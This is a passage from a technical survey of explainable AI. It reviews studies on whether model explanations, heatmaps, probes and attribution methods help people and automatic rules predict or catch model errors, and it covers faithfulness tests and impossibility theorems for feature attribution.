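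Written explanations have done better. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a language model's answer to a yes/no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked them to predict its answer to a variation of the question. Both people and language models acting as judges made better predictions when they saw the model's own explanation. However, the model generates this explanation as text, and it may not describe the computation behind the answer.

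In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the same researchers then compared this kind of text with feature attributions put into words (Hong and Roth, 2026). They used 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw how a model had answered the first question and predicted its answer to the second. The table shows how much each type of explanation changed the share of exactly correct predictions, as a range across three models.

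| Explanation of the first answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| Justification that the model wrote after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| Reasoning that the model wrote before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

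Fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

It is less clear that the judge learned much about the models. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, but also of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. In one successful case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question was when that office was founded.

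Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give a more general reason to distrust language models as stand-ins for readers. They had language models predict a classifier's outputs on test sets where the classifier was wrong half the time. A language model that always gave the true label would score 0.5. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 without explanations or examples, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors by attempting the task themselves. Adding explanations changed the scores little. For one set of biographies, an explanation that listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the label "dentist" led to the same average score as one that listed dentistry and teeth as evidence for it.

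### Trust in right and wrong answers

A reader who cannot predict the model might still use an explanation to decide whether to accept an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using difficult science and mathematics problems that participants could follow but mostly could not solve. Each condition had 25 participants, who each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong.

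| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues' figures are less clear-cut than their conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Most of the additional answers that participants accepted were right, so their overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%. Each percentage in the table rests on only about 100 judgments, so the increase in acceptance of wrong answers amounts to about four judgments, and the decrease with two-sided arguments to about seven.

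Judging by the helpfulness ratings, people can't tell a faithful account from a plausible one by reading it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments afterwards, so they could not be accounts of how R1 had reached its answers. Participants still rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding this in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning trace.

Placebo explanations have the form of a reason but contain no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) found that they produced about as much trust in a nutrition recommender as real explanations did, though the study had only 30 participants in three groups. Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes one study in which placebo explanations increased trust only when people thought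 a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of whether a song had won Eurovision, and participants tended to stick with their own intuition.

Real explanations can also improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), people who received AI recommendations were right 68% of the time without explanations and 74% with them. Trust in the AI was also higher with explanations.

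### The dispute in medicine

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors notice when a model is wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without a model's help, they were right 73.0% of the time.

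The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from a deliberately biased model for others. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
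| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps offset an estimated 2.3 points of the harm (95% confidence interval, −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore does not rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

The fault was visible in the heatmaps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The students needed only everyday knowledge to spot the snow behind the wolves, but a clinician had to notice that the model was responding to bone, work out that this made its prediction less credible, and give the prediction less weight.

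*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) reviews the case against such explanations before arguing for them. Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold", describing them as rationalizations that reassure users without giving them real understanding. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations must be partly wrong, since a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. Ghassemi and colleagues add that explaining how a model arrived at an output does not show that a doctor should accept it.

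Rudin's argument applies well to a simplified copy of a model, but less well to an account of a single output. Deleting a sentence about the museum shows exactly how that deletion changes the answer's probability, without reproducing the language model. The objection from Ghassemi and colleagues is harder to answer. When the model misread the weekday sentence, the ablation correctly identified the cause of its answer, but the answer was wrong.

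Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations often don't match the process behind their judgments either, yet people still find them useful. On this view, explanations should be judged by whether they improve decisions. Their main example is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a heatmap. They were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Other results are weaker. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

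These findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how easily the reader can check the output. *Augmentation or erosion?* hypothesizes that AI helps when it directs a clinician to a specific finding that they can inspect with little effort. For example, a radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion. If the collarbone is highlighted, the radiologist has no comparable finding to check, because the problem is that the model used the collarbone at all.

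Explanations may be more useful to people who have time to investigate the model itself. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look revealed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Such a model could fail if visiting habits changed, and an engineer who knows this can fix it before any doctor has to notice the problem.

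### Contestability

Patients and benefit applicants have a different use for explanations, which is to contest decisions about them. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) calls a decision contestable when an affected person can examine the reasoning behind it, identify a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. Leonelli argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support this, because someone who disputes a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing an approximation of the model rather than the model itself.

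Suppose a model rejects an application for housing benefit, and the explanation gives the applicant's income as the main reason. The applicant could object that the recorded income is wrong. If the explanation is faithful, correcting the figure should change the model's output. If the model relied on the postcode instead, the applicant can get the income corrected and still be refused the benefit. An organisation that would rather avoid challenges may also prefer an explanation that gives the applicant nothing useful to contest.

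Leonelli's objection is too sweeping, though, because the applicant could ask the organisation to rerun the model with the corrected income, and the result would be evidence about the model. No attribution can settle whether income *should* count, or how much. Leonelli proposes to address that by routing decisions through a probabilistic model whose variables and assumptions experts specify in advance. The proposal still lacks a reliable way to translate ordinary language into those variables.

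### Replacing the reader with a rule

A rule responds to an explanation only through the score s = r(e), so it treats two explanations with the same score identically, however different they look to a person. Suppose the drop of 4.0 in the museum example had belonged to the sentence about Mill Street. A person would find it bizarre that the answer about opening hours depended on the address, and might discount the explanation, ask for another or look up the hours. The rule would still release the answer, because the largest drop would still be 4.0. An eloquent paragraph on why the museum must open at 11 could persuade a person, but it would leave s unchanged.

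The rule therefore doesn't reject an explanation for looking strange or trust one for looking plausible, as a person might. A designer can restore some of the protection against strange explanations, for instance by having the system send unusual ones to a person. Simulatability also loses most of its purpose, because by the time the rule runs, the system already has the model's output and only has to check whether it is acceptable. Contestability still matters to anyone the decision affects, who may now have to dispute the score and the threshold as well as the model's output.

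Plausibility affects a rule only if the score measures it. REX measures it deliberately, by learning from people's ratings of explanations. A system can also measure it by accident, if it has a language model read the explanation and uses the verdict as the score. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as readers, using forecasts of a household's electricity consumption. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated the size of each forecast's error and were always given the SHAP values. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a written explanation, 3.95 with one and 3.90 with one that described a different week. Accuracy barely differed, at 45%, 48% and 46% respectively.

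The researchers then corrupted the inputs, which made the forecasts unreliable, and generated new explanations that accurately described the resulting SHAP values. The judges recognized 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the written explanations and 15% with them.

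## Does the explanation add information to the output itself?

A rule that ignores how an explanation looks can benefit from its score only if the score separates good outputs from bad ones better than the numbers the system already has. In the museum example, the system had the answer's log-probability, −0.4, before it deleted any sentences. If the answers with small drops are mostly those with low probabilities, a threshold on the probability would catch them without extra computation. The incremental value of an explanation is how much the decision improves when the rule uses the explanation in addition to the signals already available.

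### Measuring incremental value

To measure it, researchers fit the rule twice on the same labelled cases, once with the available signals S and once with S plus the explanation score E. They then compare the two versions on held-out cases:

Δ = AUROC(S + E) − AUROC(S)

Comparing E alone with S alone does not show whether E adds information to S. Suppose a confidence check catches 60 of 100 wrong answers, and an explanation check also catches 60, with the same number of false alarms. Both may catch the same 60, which would make the second check useless, or the explanation check may catch 35 of the 40 that the confidence check missed. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes this point about probes. Training one probe on a model's internal representation and another on a baseline estimates only the difference between two amounts of information, and that difference can be zero whether or not the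 representation adds information to the baseline.

The result also depends on how the researchers choose E. If they try twenty explanation scores and report the one that does best on the held-out cases, some of the gain is luck. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) avoids this with its "Quiver of Arrows" test. The test picks the best method on validation data twice, once from the existing methods and once from a set that also includes the new ones, and compares only the two winners on test data.

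### Heatmaps at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether anatomical enrichment, their measure of how strongly a heatmap concentrates on the chest, adds information to the model's output. They trained two models on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States: a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), which splits the image into patches and relates them through attention. They evaluated both models at three sites: NIH, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. With 8 to 12 findings per radiograph, the 25,554 test radiographs gave 303,768 decisions per model.

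The main analysis concerned flags, the findings that a model classified as positive. Depending on the model and site, between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong. The baseline S combined two signals: the decision margin, which is the distance between the model's log-odds and the finding's threshold, and how closely the model's probabilities agreed for the radiograph and its mirror image. The researchers fitted a logistic model to these signals, with and without enrichment, on half of the NIH test patients, and tested it on the other half and at the other sites. In the AUROCs below, correct flags are the positive cases.

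| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and agreement | Enrichment added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.002 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.005 |
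| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The heatmaps changed almost completely when the researchers randomized the weights of the model's final layer, so they reflected the model to some degree, but they did not show which flags were wrong.

For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment made error detection worse, the only change in the table whose confidence interval excludes zero. At NIH, among flags with similar margins and agreement, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted model gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right, so the weight had the wrong sign. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal between the two sites, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

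Much of the reversal probably comes from which findings the model flagged at each site. At NIH, the median enrichment was 1.94 for flags of an enlarged heart and 1.44 for flags of infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. If heart flags are wrong more often than infiltration flags at one hospital and less often at another, enrichment will seem to predict errors in opposite directions, even if it carries no information about individual flags. Within single findings, the median AUROC for enrichment was close to chance at both sites (0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi). Label quality may also have contributed. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right.

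Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi corrected the sign, but the gain was only 0.009, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Enrichment was also a poor way to choose which flags to keep. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, keeping the more confident half lowered the share of wrong flags to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment raised the share of wrong flags from 63.6% for all flags to 64.8%.

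The models' thresholds were a bigger problem. At Stanford, the convolutional network missed almost all cases of edema, and its recall for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136, even though it still ranked images well for both findings. The transformer's recall for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) rose from 0.495 to 0.700. Chapagai and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals with labelled local cases use them to re-tune thresholds and confidence scores rather than to calibrate an explanation check. However, they tested only one summary of the heatmaps, and note that others, such as disagreement between explanation methods, might behave differently.

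### When a heatmap rearranges the score

In some networks, part of what a heatmap contains is by construction the model's own score. The last layers of the convolutional network produce 1,024 feature maps Aₖ, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The network averages each map over its cells and computes the score for finding c as a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant b_c. The class activation map uses the same weights w but skips the averaging, so each cell (u, v) has its own value:

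M_c(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ_c Aₖ(u, v)

Adding up the values of all H × W cells gives back the score:

Σ M_c(u, v) = HW · (z_c − b_c)

For example, a two-by-two map with the values 4, 0, 0, 0 and another with 1, 1, 1, 1 have the same total, so they imply the same score and differ only in where the evidence lies. In a network of this type, Grad-CAM is the same map with negative values set to zero, apart from a constant factor. An explanation score that measured the total strength of the full map would therefore just repeat the model's output.

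Enrichment measures where the evidence is, so it does not have to duplicate the margin, and for flags the two were almost uncorrelated. It failed because the location of the evidence had little to do with whether the flag was right. A confident false positive also requires strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a correct flag.

Redundancy did matter for missed findings, which were present but not flagged by the model. The convolutional network's maps were more concentrated for missed findings than for correct negatives. In Hanoi, a rule that treated high enrichment as suspicious would have had an AUROC of 0.78. However, the evidence for these missed findings fell just short of the threshold, so the margin already identified them with an AUROC of 0.84. When Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to the detector fitted at NIH, the AUROC for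 missed findings rose by less than 0.01 for both models. Refitting with local labels gave larger gains at Stanford, of 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer. The maps did contain some additional information there, but a hospital would need its own labelled cases to use it.

### Probes in driving systems

Enrichment reduces a heatmap to one number, so it may discard too much. An activation probe can use hundreds of internal values. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested probes on two systems: LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car from its camera images, and VAD, which plans the car's path for the next three seconds. Under the paper's main definition of failure, LaneSegNet failed when its lane map was off by more than half a metre on average, and VAD failed when its path was more than two metres on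 average from the recorded driver's. The probes predicted these failures well, with AUROCs of 0.780 for LaneSegNet and 0.868 for VAD.

Monitors without access to the models' internals did better. For LaneSegNet, the researchers described the predicted lanes with 167 numbers, such as their length, curvature and confidence. For VAD, they used 24 numbers covering the car's current motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. They gave a third monitor both kinds of input.

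| Failure | Probe | State and output | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane map off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Path off by more than 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Path more than 1 m to the side | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final heading off by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Internal access did not give a statistically resolved gain in any of these cases, though a small gain remains possible. Across five training runs for LaneSegNet, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Extra inputs can even reduce performance, because the classifier has to learn from limited data which of them to ignore. For VAD, the researchers were adding 512 numbers to 24. For LaneSegNet, they also combined the final scores of the two monitors, which largely avoids this problem. The gain was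 0.007, and the interval again included zero.

The output monitor may have an unfair advantage on path errors, since the researchers define the failure partly by the planned path. The probe also did not help with road-boundary contact, which is a stricter test because it depends on a map that the output monitor never receives.

A weaker baseline would have reversed the conclusion. When VAD failure was defined more broadly to include collisions, the probe scored 0.844, higher than a baseline using only the car's motion and the command (0.753) or only the path and the command (0.815). But a baseline using all three inputs scored 0.900, and adding the probe's inputs lowered this to 0.890.

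The heading results also show how a monitor can score well without recognizing failures. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone scores 0.795. On strongly curved paths, where most of these errors occur, every monitor performed close to chance.

### Where internal evidence helps

Other experiments have found gains. On one of three datasets, for example, attribution-based calibrators judged answers almost 7 percentage points more accurately than a control without attributions. The gain depends partly on how much the output already reveals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a strong baseline for two language models from the prompt, the text and form of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They added a score from a classifier trained on the model's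 hidden states (its internal activations). In one task, the models had to recall the official identifier of a security weakness or attack technique, and an identifier that did not exist counted as an error. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Gain for Qwen2.5 7B | Gain for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling an identifier | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.029 | 0.060 |

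All four confidence intervals lie above zero. Hidden states alone detected errors better in the recall task but added less there. For Qwen, the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so hidden states could add almost nothing. A multiple-choice letter reveals much less. But when Li and colleagues gave the multiple-choice baseline the model's full response as well as the selected option, the gain for Llama fell from 0.060 to 0.039, which means about a third of the apparent internal information was in the text.

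*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports similar gains for reasoning errors. A classifier using text features had AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.773 for two model sizes, and adding a probe's score raised them by 0.037 and 0.041.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe a "headroom law" for image classifiers, which says that internal evidence helps more when the model's confidence is of poorer quality. They compared two versions of the same vision transformer that differed in how well their confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones. Internal evidence raised the AUROC by 0.42 percentage points for the version with poorer confidence and by 0.08 for the other. But headroom alone does not guarantee a gain. In the radiograph study, enrichment did not help even though the margin's AUROC for flags was only about 0.65.

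The evidence must also capture something the confidence does not. Just before its final layer, this transformer represents an image as 768 numbers, and the confidence reduces them to one, so most small changes to them have almost no effect on the confidence. To examine which of the discarded information was useful, Shin and Kim measured how unusual an image's internal representation was. Comparing the image only with the predicted class, instead of with the whole training set, improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when they used the measure alone. The advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the measure with the confidence, because the confidence already reflects how clearly an image belongs to its class.

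Their method, CANARY, therefore discards the 512 directions in which the representations vary most, which contain most of the information that separates the classes. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance to the hundredth-nearest training image that the model correctly assigned to the same class. A large distance means the image is unusual for its class in ways the model's confidence largely doesn't reflect. In 379 of 385 combinations of model and altered or unfamiliar test data, adding this distance to the confidence gave an AUROC at least as high as confidence alone, and the largest loss was 0.0002. The researchers chose the weight on the distance using ordinary validation images, and unlike the weight on enrichment, it remained useful when the data changed.

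A system can also obtain new information by querying the model again. Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Their method checks the image against the class name "camel" and against attributes such as humps and a shaggy coat, and it lowers the confidence if the best-matching attributes belong to several classes. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the method had an AUROC of 0.873, below the 0.889 of ordinary confidence. But at the threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, it accepted 51% of the wrong ones, compared with 59% for ordinary confidence, an improvement that AUROC alone would not show. The experiment replaced ordinary confidence with the new score, so the value of using both is unknown.

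The evidence for attribution graphs has a similar gap. Some of the features that Zhao and colleagues used to check reasoning steps come from the output itself. Even without those features, their method clearly beat the best single output score on arithmetic, so the graph probably adds information on that task. Comparing the method with a classifier trained on all the output scores together would have shown how much.

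The size of an explanation has also served as an error signal. In *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) explained each prediction with a set of pixels and proved that, if those pixels stay fixed, no small change to the others can alter the prediction. Their method drops as many pixels from the set as this guarantee allows. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels when the prediction was right and 399 when it was wrong.

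A classifier that used both explanation size and confidence could tell right predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. The paper does not report a result for the same classifier with confidence alone, so it is unclear how much size contributes. The two measures probably overlap, because when two classes are nearly tied, small changes to a few pixels can alter the prediction, so the explanation has to include more pixels, and the confidence is also low. An explanation took about 28 seconds on average for the small digit network and more than six minutes for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, whereas the confidence is available immediately.

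### Why repetition can help a person but not a rule

*Explanations are a Means to an End* contains a proof that an explanation computed from the input and the prediction is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. If R is the expected utility of the best possible decisions given some information, X the input, Ŷ the prediction and Z the explanation, then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation can only rearrange or discard information already in the input X and the prediction Ŷ. By the same reasoning, even the prediction has no value to an ideal decision-maker with the full input, who could diagnose the radiograph without a model.

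A heatmap that highlights a small lesion on a radiograph adds no information to the image, but it can help a radiologist who would have overlooked the lesion. Similarly, highlighting the sentence about Sundays saves a reader from searching the context for it. However, the same paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

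An automatic rule is not an ideal decision-maker either, because it usually receives a few numbers and not the whole input. An explanation can therefore help if it extracts something from the input or the model that those numbers lack, as CANARY's distance does. But the rule already uses the numbers it receives, so a score that merely repeats them adds nothing. The system still has to compute that score for every case, and the designer has to give it a weight that may be wrong at the next site. In the Hanoi results, the margin alone detected the convolutional network's wrong flags better than the margin combined with either mirror-image agreement or enrichment.

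## What can an explanation guarantee about the model?

A designer can measure an explanation's incremental value on labelled cases without knowing whether the explanation is faithful to the model's computation. Faithfulness is harder to establish because researchers have no list of the true reasons for a neural network's output to compare an explanation against. They instead test explanations indirectly, by changing the input or the model and observing the result, or try to prove mathematically what an explanation implies.

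### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes parts of the input, starting with those the explanation ranks highest. If the ranking is right, the model's output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked parts first, so the output should rise quickly. For images, removing a pixel means replacing it with a reference value such as black. If φ is the probability of the predicted class, the two scores are averages over several fractions q:

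deletion = average of φ(x with the top-ranked fraction q replaced)

insertion = average of φ(x with the bottom-ranked fraction q replaced)

A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines them by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Similar tests for text measure comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction after removing the top features, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those features. Sarpong and Commey list both among several definitions of faithfulness that are not equivalent. Another definition on their list requires completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy automatically.

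Deletion and insertion tests can disagree sharply. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared attribution methods on photographs classified by VGG16, a convolutional network. Integrated gradients had the best deletion score (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the choice of baseline. Part of the problem is that blacking out half of a photograph makes it unlike the images the model was trained on. If the output then falls, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the image may just be too different from the training images.

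The model can also give the same output for the altered input but compute it differently. Suppose the language model in the museum example also learned in training that the museum opens at 11 on Sundays. With the Sunday sentence in the context, it copies the time from there. Without the sentence, it uses what it learned in training, and the answer's probability hardly drops. The small drop correctly measures the effect of removing the sentence, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the model didn't use the sentence to produce the original answer.

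Zhang and McMillan call the equivalent problem in image classifiers pathway rerouting. To expose it, they built an optimizer that searches for the map with the highest possible insertion score. On VGG16 it reached 0.729, while the best existing method in their comparison reached 0.487. They then identified the internal channels that had supported the prediction on the original photograph. They switched off one channel at a time, always the one whose loss reduced the class probability most, until the probability had fallen below half its original value. With those channels off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

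ρ = insertion score without the channels / insertion score with them

On two convolutional networks, ρ was between 0.36 and 0.46 for every other method in this comparison, so more than half of the score disappeared. For the optimized maps, it was 0.79 and 0.82. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference for any method. The pixels in the optimized maps therefore controlled the output, but mostly through features that had played little part in the original prediction. Starting from a black image, the optimizer also made convolutional networks predict a requested class in 93% to 100% of attempts.

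Ordinary attribution methods don't optimize the insertion score, which is probably why they did much better on this check. But a team that picks its method or settings by insertion score is also optimizing for it, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* presents a method that optimizes the curves directly. To fix this, Zhang and McMillan block any optimization step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. The strictest version lowered ρ on VGG16 to 0.36 and still had an insertion score of 0.512.

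ρ ranks explanation methods, but it has no threshold below which an explanation counts as faithful. Switching off channels can also put the network into an unnatural state, which is the same objection raised against blacking out pixels in the input.

### One attribution, three behaviours

Mathematical properties might offer a firmer guarantee. One is completeness, which in its general form requires

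Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where X is drawn from a baseline. Integrated gradients usually take a single input as the baseline, and SHAP takes a dataset. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) contains a short proof that the baseline is indispensable. If a model returns 5 for every input, no feature affects the output and each should receive zero, but the zeros cannot add up to 5.

The other property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), then feature j must get the same attribution as it would from fⱼ alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

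Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties guarantee nothing about how the output responds to small changes to the input. For example, suppose a model uses only an applicant's income to estimate the probability that they will repay a loan. The applicant earns 30,000 euros, and the baseline is an income of zero. Here are three possible models, each linear between the values shown.

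| Income (thousands) | 0 | 25 | 30 | 35 | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal f(30) − f(0), which is 0.2 for all three models. But earning a little more would help the applicant under model A, make no difference under B and hurt them under C. The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant's income stays the same. If model A returned 0.9 at an income of zero and fell to 0.3 at 25,000, the attribution would change to −0.4, even with the same behaviour between 25,000 and 35,000.

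The general theorem concerns a test that sees only the attribution and must decide between two behaviours near x, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity be the probability that the test answers "falling" when the model falls, and specificity the probability that it answers "rising" when the model rises, each for the least favourable model. Then for any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

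A coin flip achieves equality, so no test is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof generalizes the table. For a model that depends only on feature j, completeness and linearity make the attribution equal to the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. Because some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of x, we can choose any behaviour inside the neighbourhood and adjust the model outside it to produce any desired attribution. We can therefore construct a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution. If the test returns "falling" with probability τ given that attribution, it does so for both models, so its sensitivity is at most τ and its specificity is at most 1 − τ.

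The theorem applies to any model class rich enough to contain such functions, including ReLU networks beyond toy size. It does not apply to the gradient, which is not complete and does not depend on a baseline. The gradient is correct for small enough changes, with slopes of 0.04, 0 and −0.04 per thousand euros for the three models. But it can be zero even for the only input a model uses, so it cannot replace a comparison with a baseline.

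Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think the problem extends beyond worst cases like model C, which training may rarely produce. First, for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, they prove that under certain baselines the attribution has the opposite sign to the slope more than a quarter of the time. Second, they trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to predict if increasing a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on both. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient could do better on simple tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images. The image test was hard because it treated each pixel as a separate feature.

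They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times. For example, running the model at an income of 35,000 shows what it outputs there. This approach suits a runtime rule quite well, because its designer has to decide in advance what the rule will check.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues approach the problem from the side of the recipient. Suppose the recipient knows that the model f belongs to some class of functions F, such as all decision trees, and has seen the prediction f(x₀). An explanation is useful if it narrows down which function in the class f might be. They define two sets:

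F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with e(g, x₀) = e(f, x₀)

The explanation is informative if F_explain is less complex than F_predict. The measure is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the functions in a set can match random labels:

R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

Here the xᵢ are n random inputs and each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the set contains a matching function for almost any pattern of labels, then we can infer little about f's outputs from knowing that f is in the set.

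An explanation can be faithful without being informative. A method that returns the prediction itself as the explanation is perfectly faithful, but it rules out no functions beyond those the prediction already rules out. At the other extreme, if F contains only linear functions, the prediction and the gradient together determine f.

For the class of all differentiable functions with bounded outputs, the gradient is not informative. We can bend the function in F_predict that best matches the random labels, within a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of the sampled inputs, so that its gradient at x₀ equals that of f. The bent function belongs to F_explain and matches the labels just as well, so restricting the class to F_explain does not lower the complexity.

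SHAP is harder to manipulate in this way because it depends on the model's outputs far from x₀, but Günther and colleagues prove the same result for decision trees of unlimited depth. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one coordinate with x₀. A deep enough tree can match any labels at the sampled inputs, using regions small enough to avoid those points, and still have the required average output and SHAP values.

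Restricting the class of models, or adding to the explanation, makes it informative again.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with bounded outputs | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and cannot change quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Decision trees with a known maximum depth |
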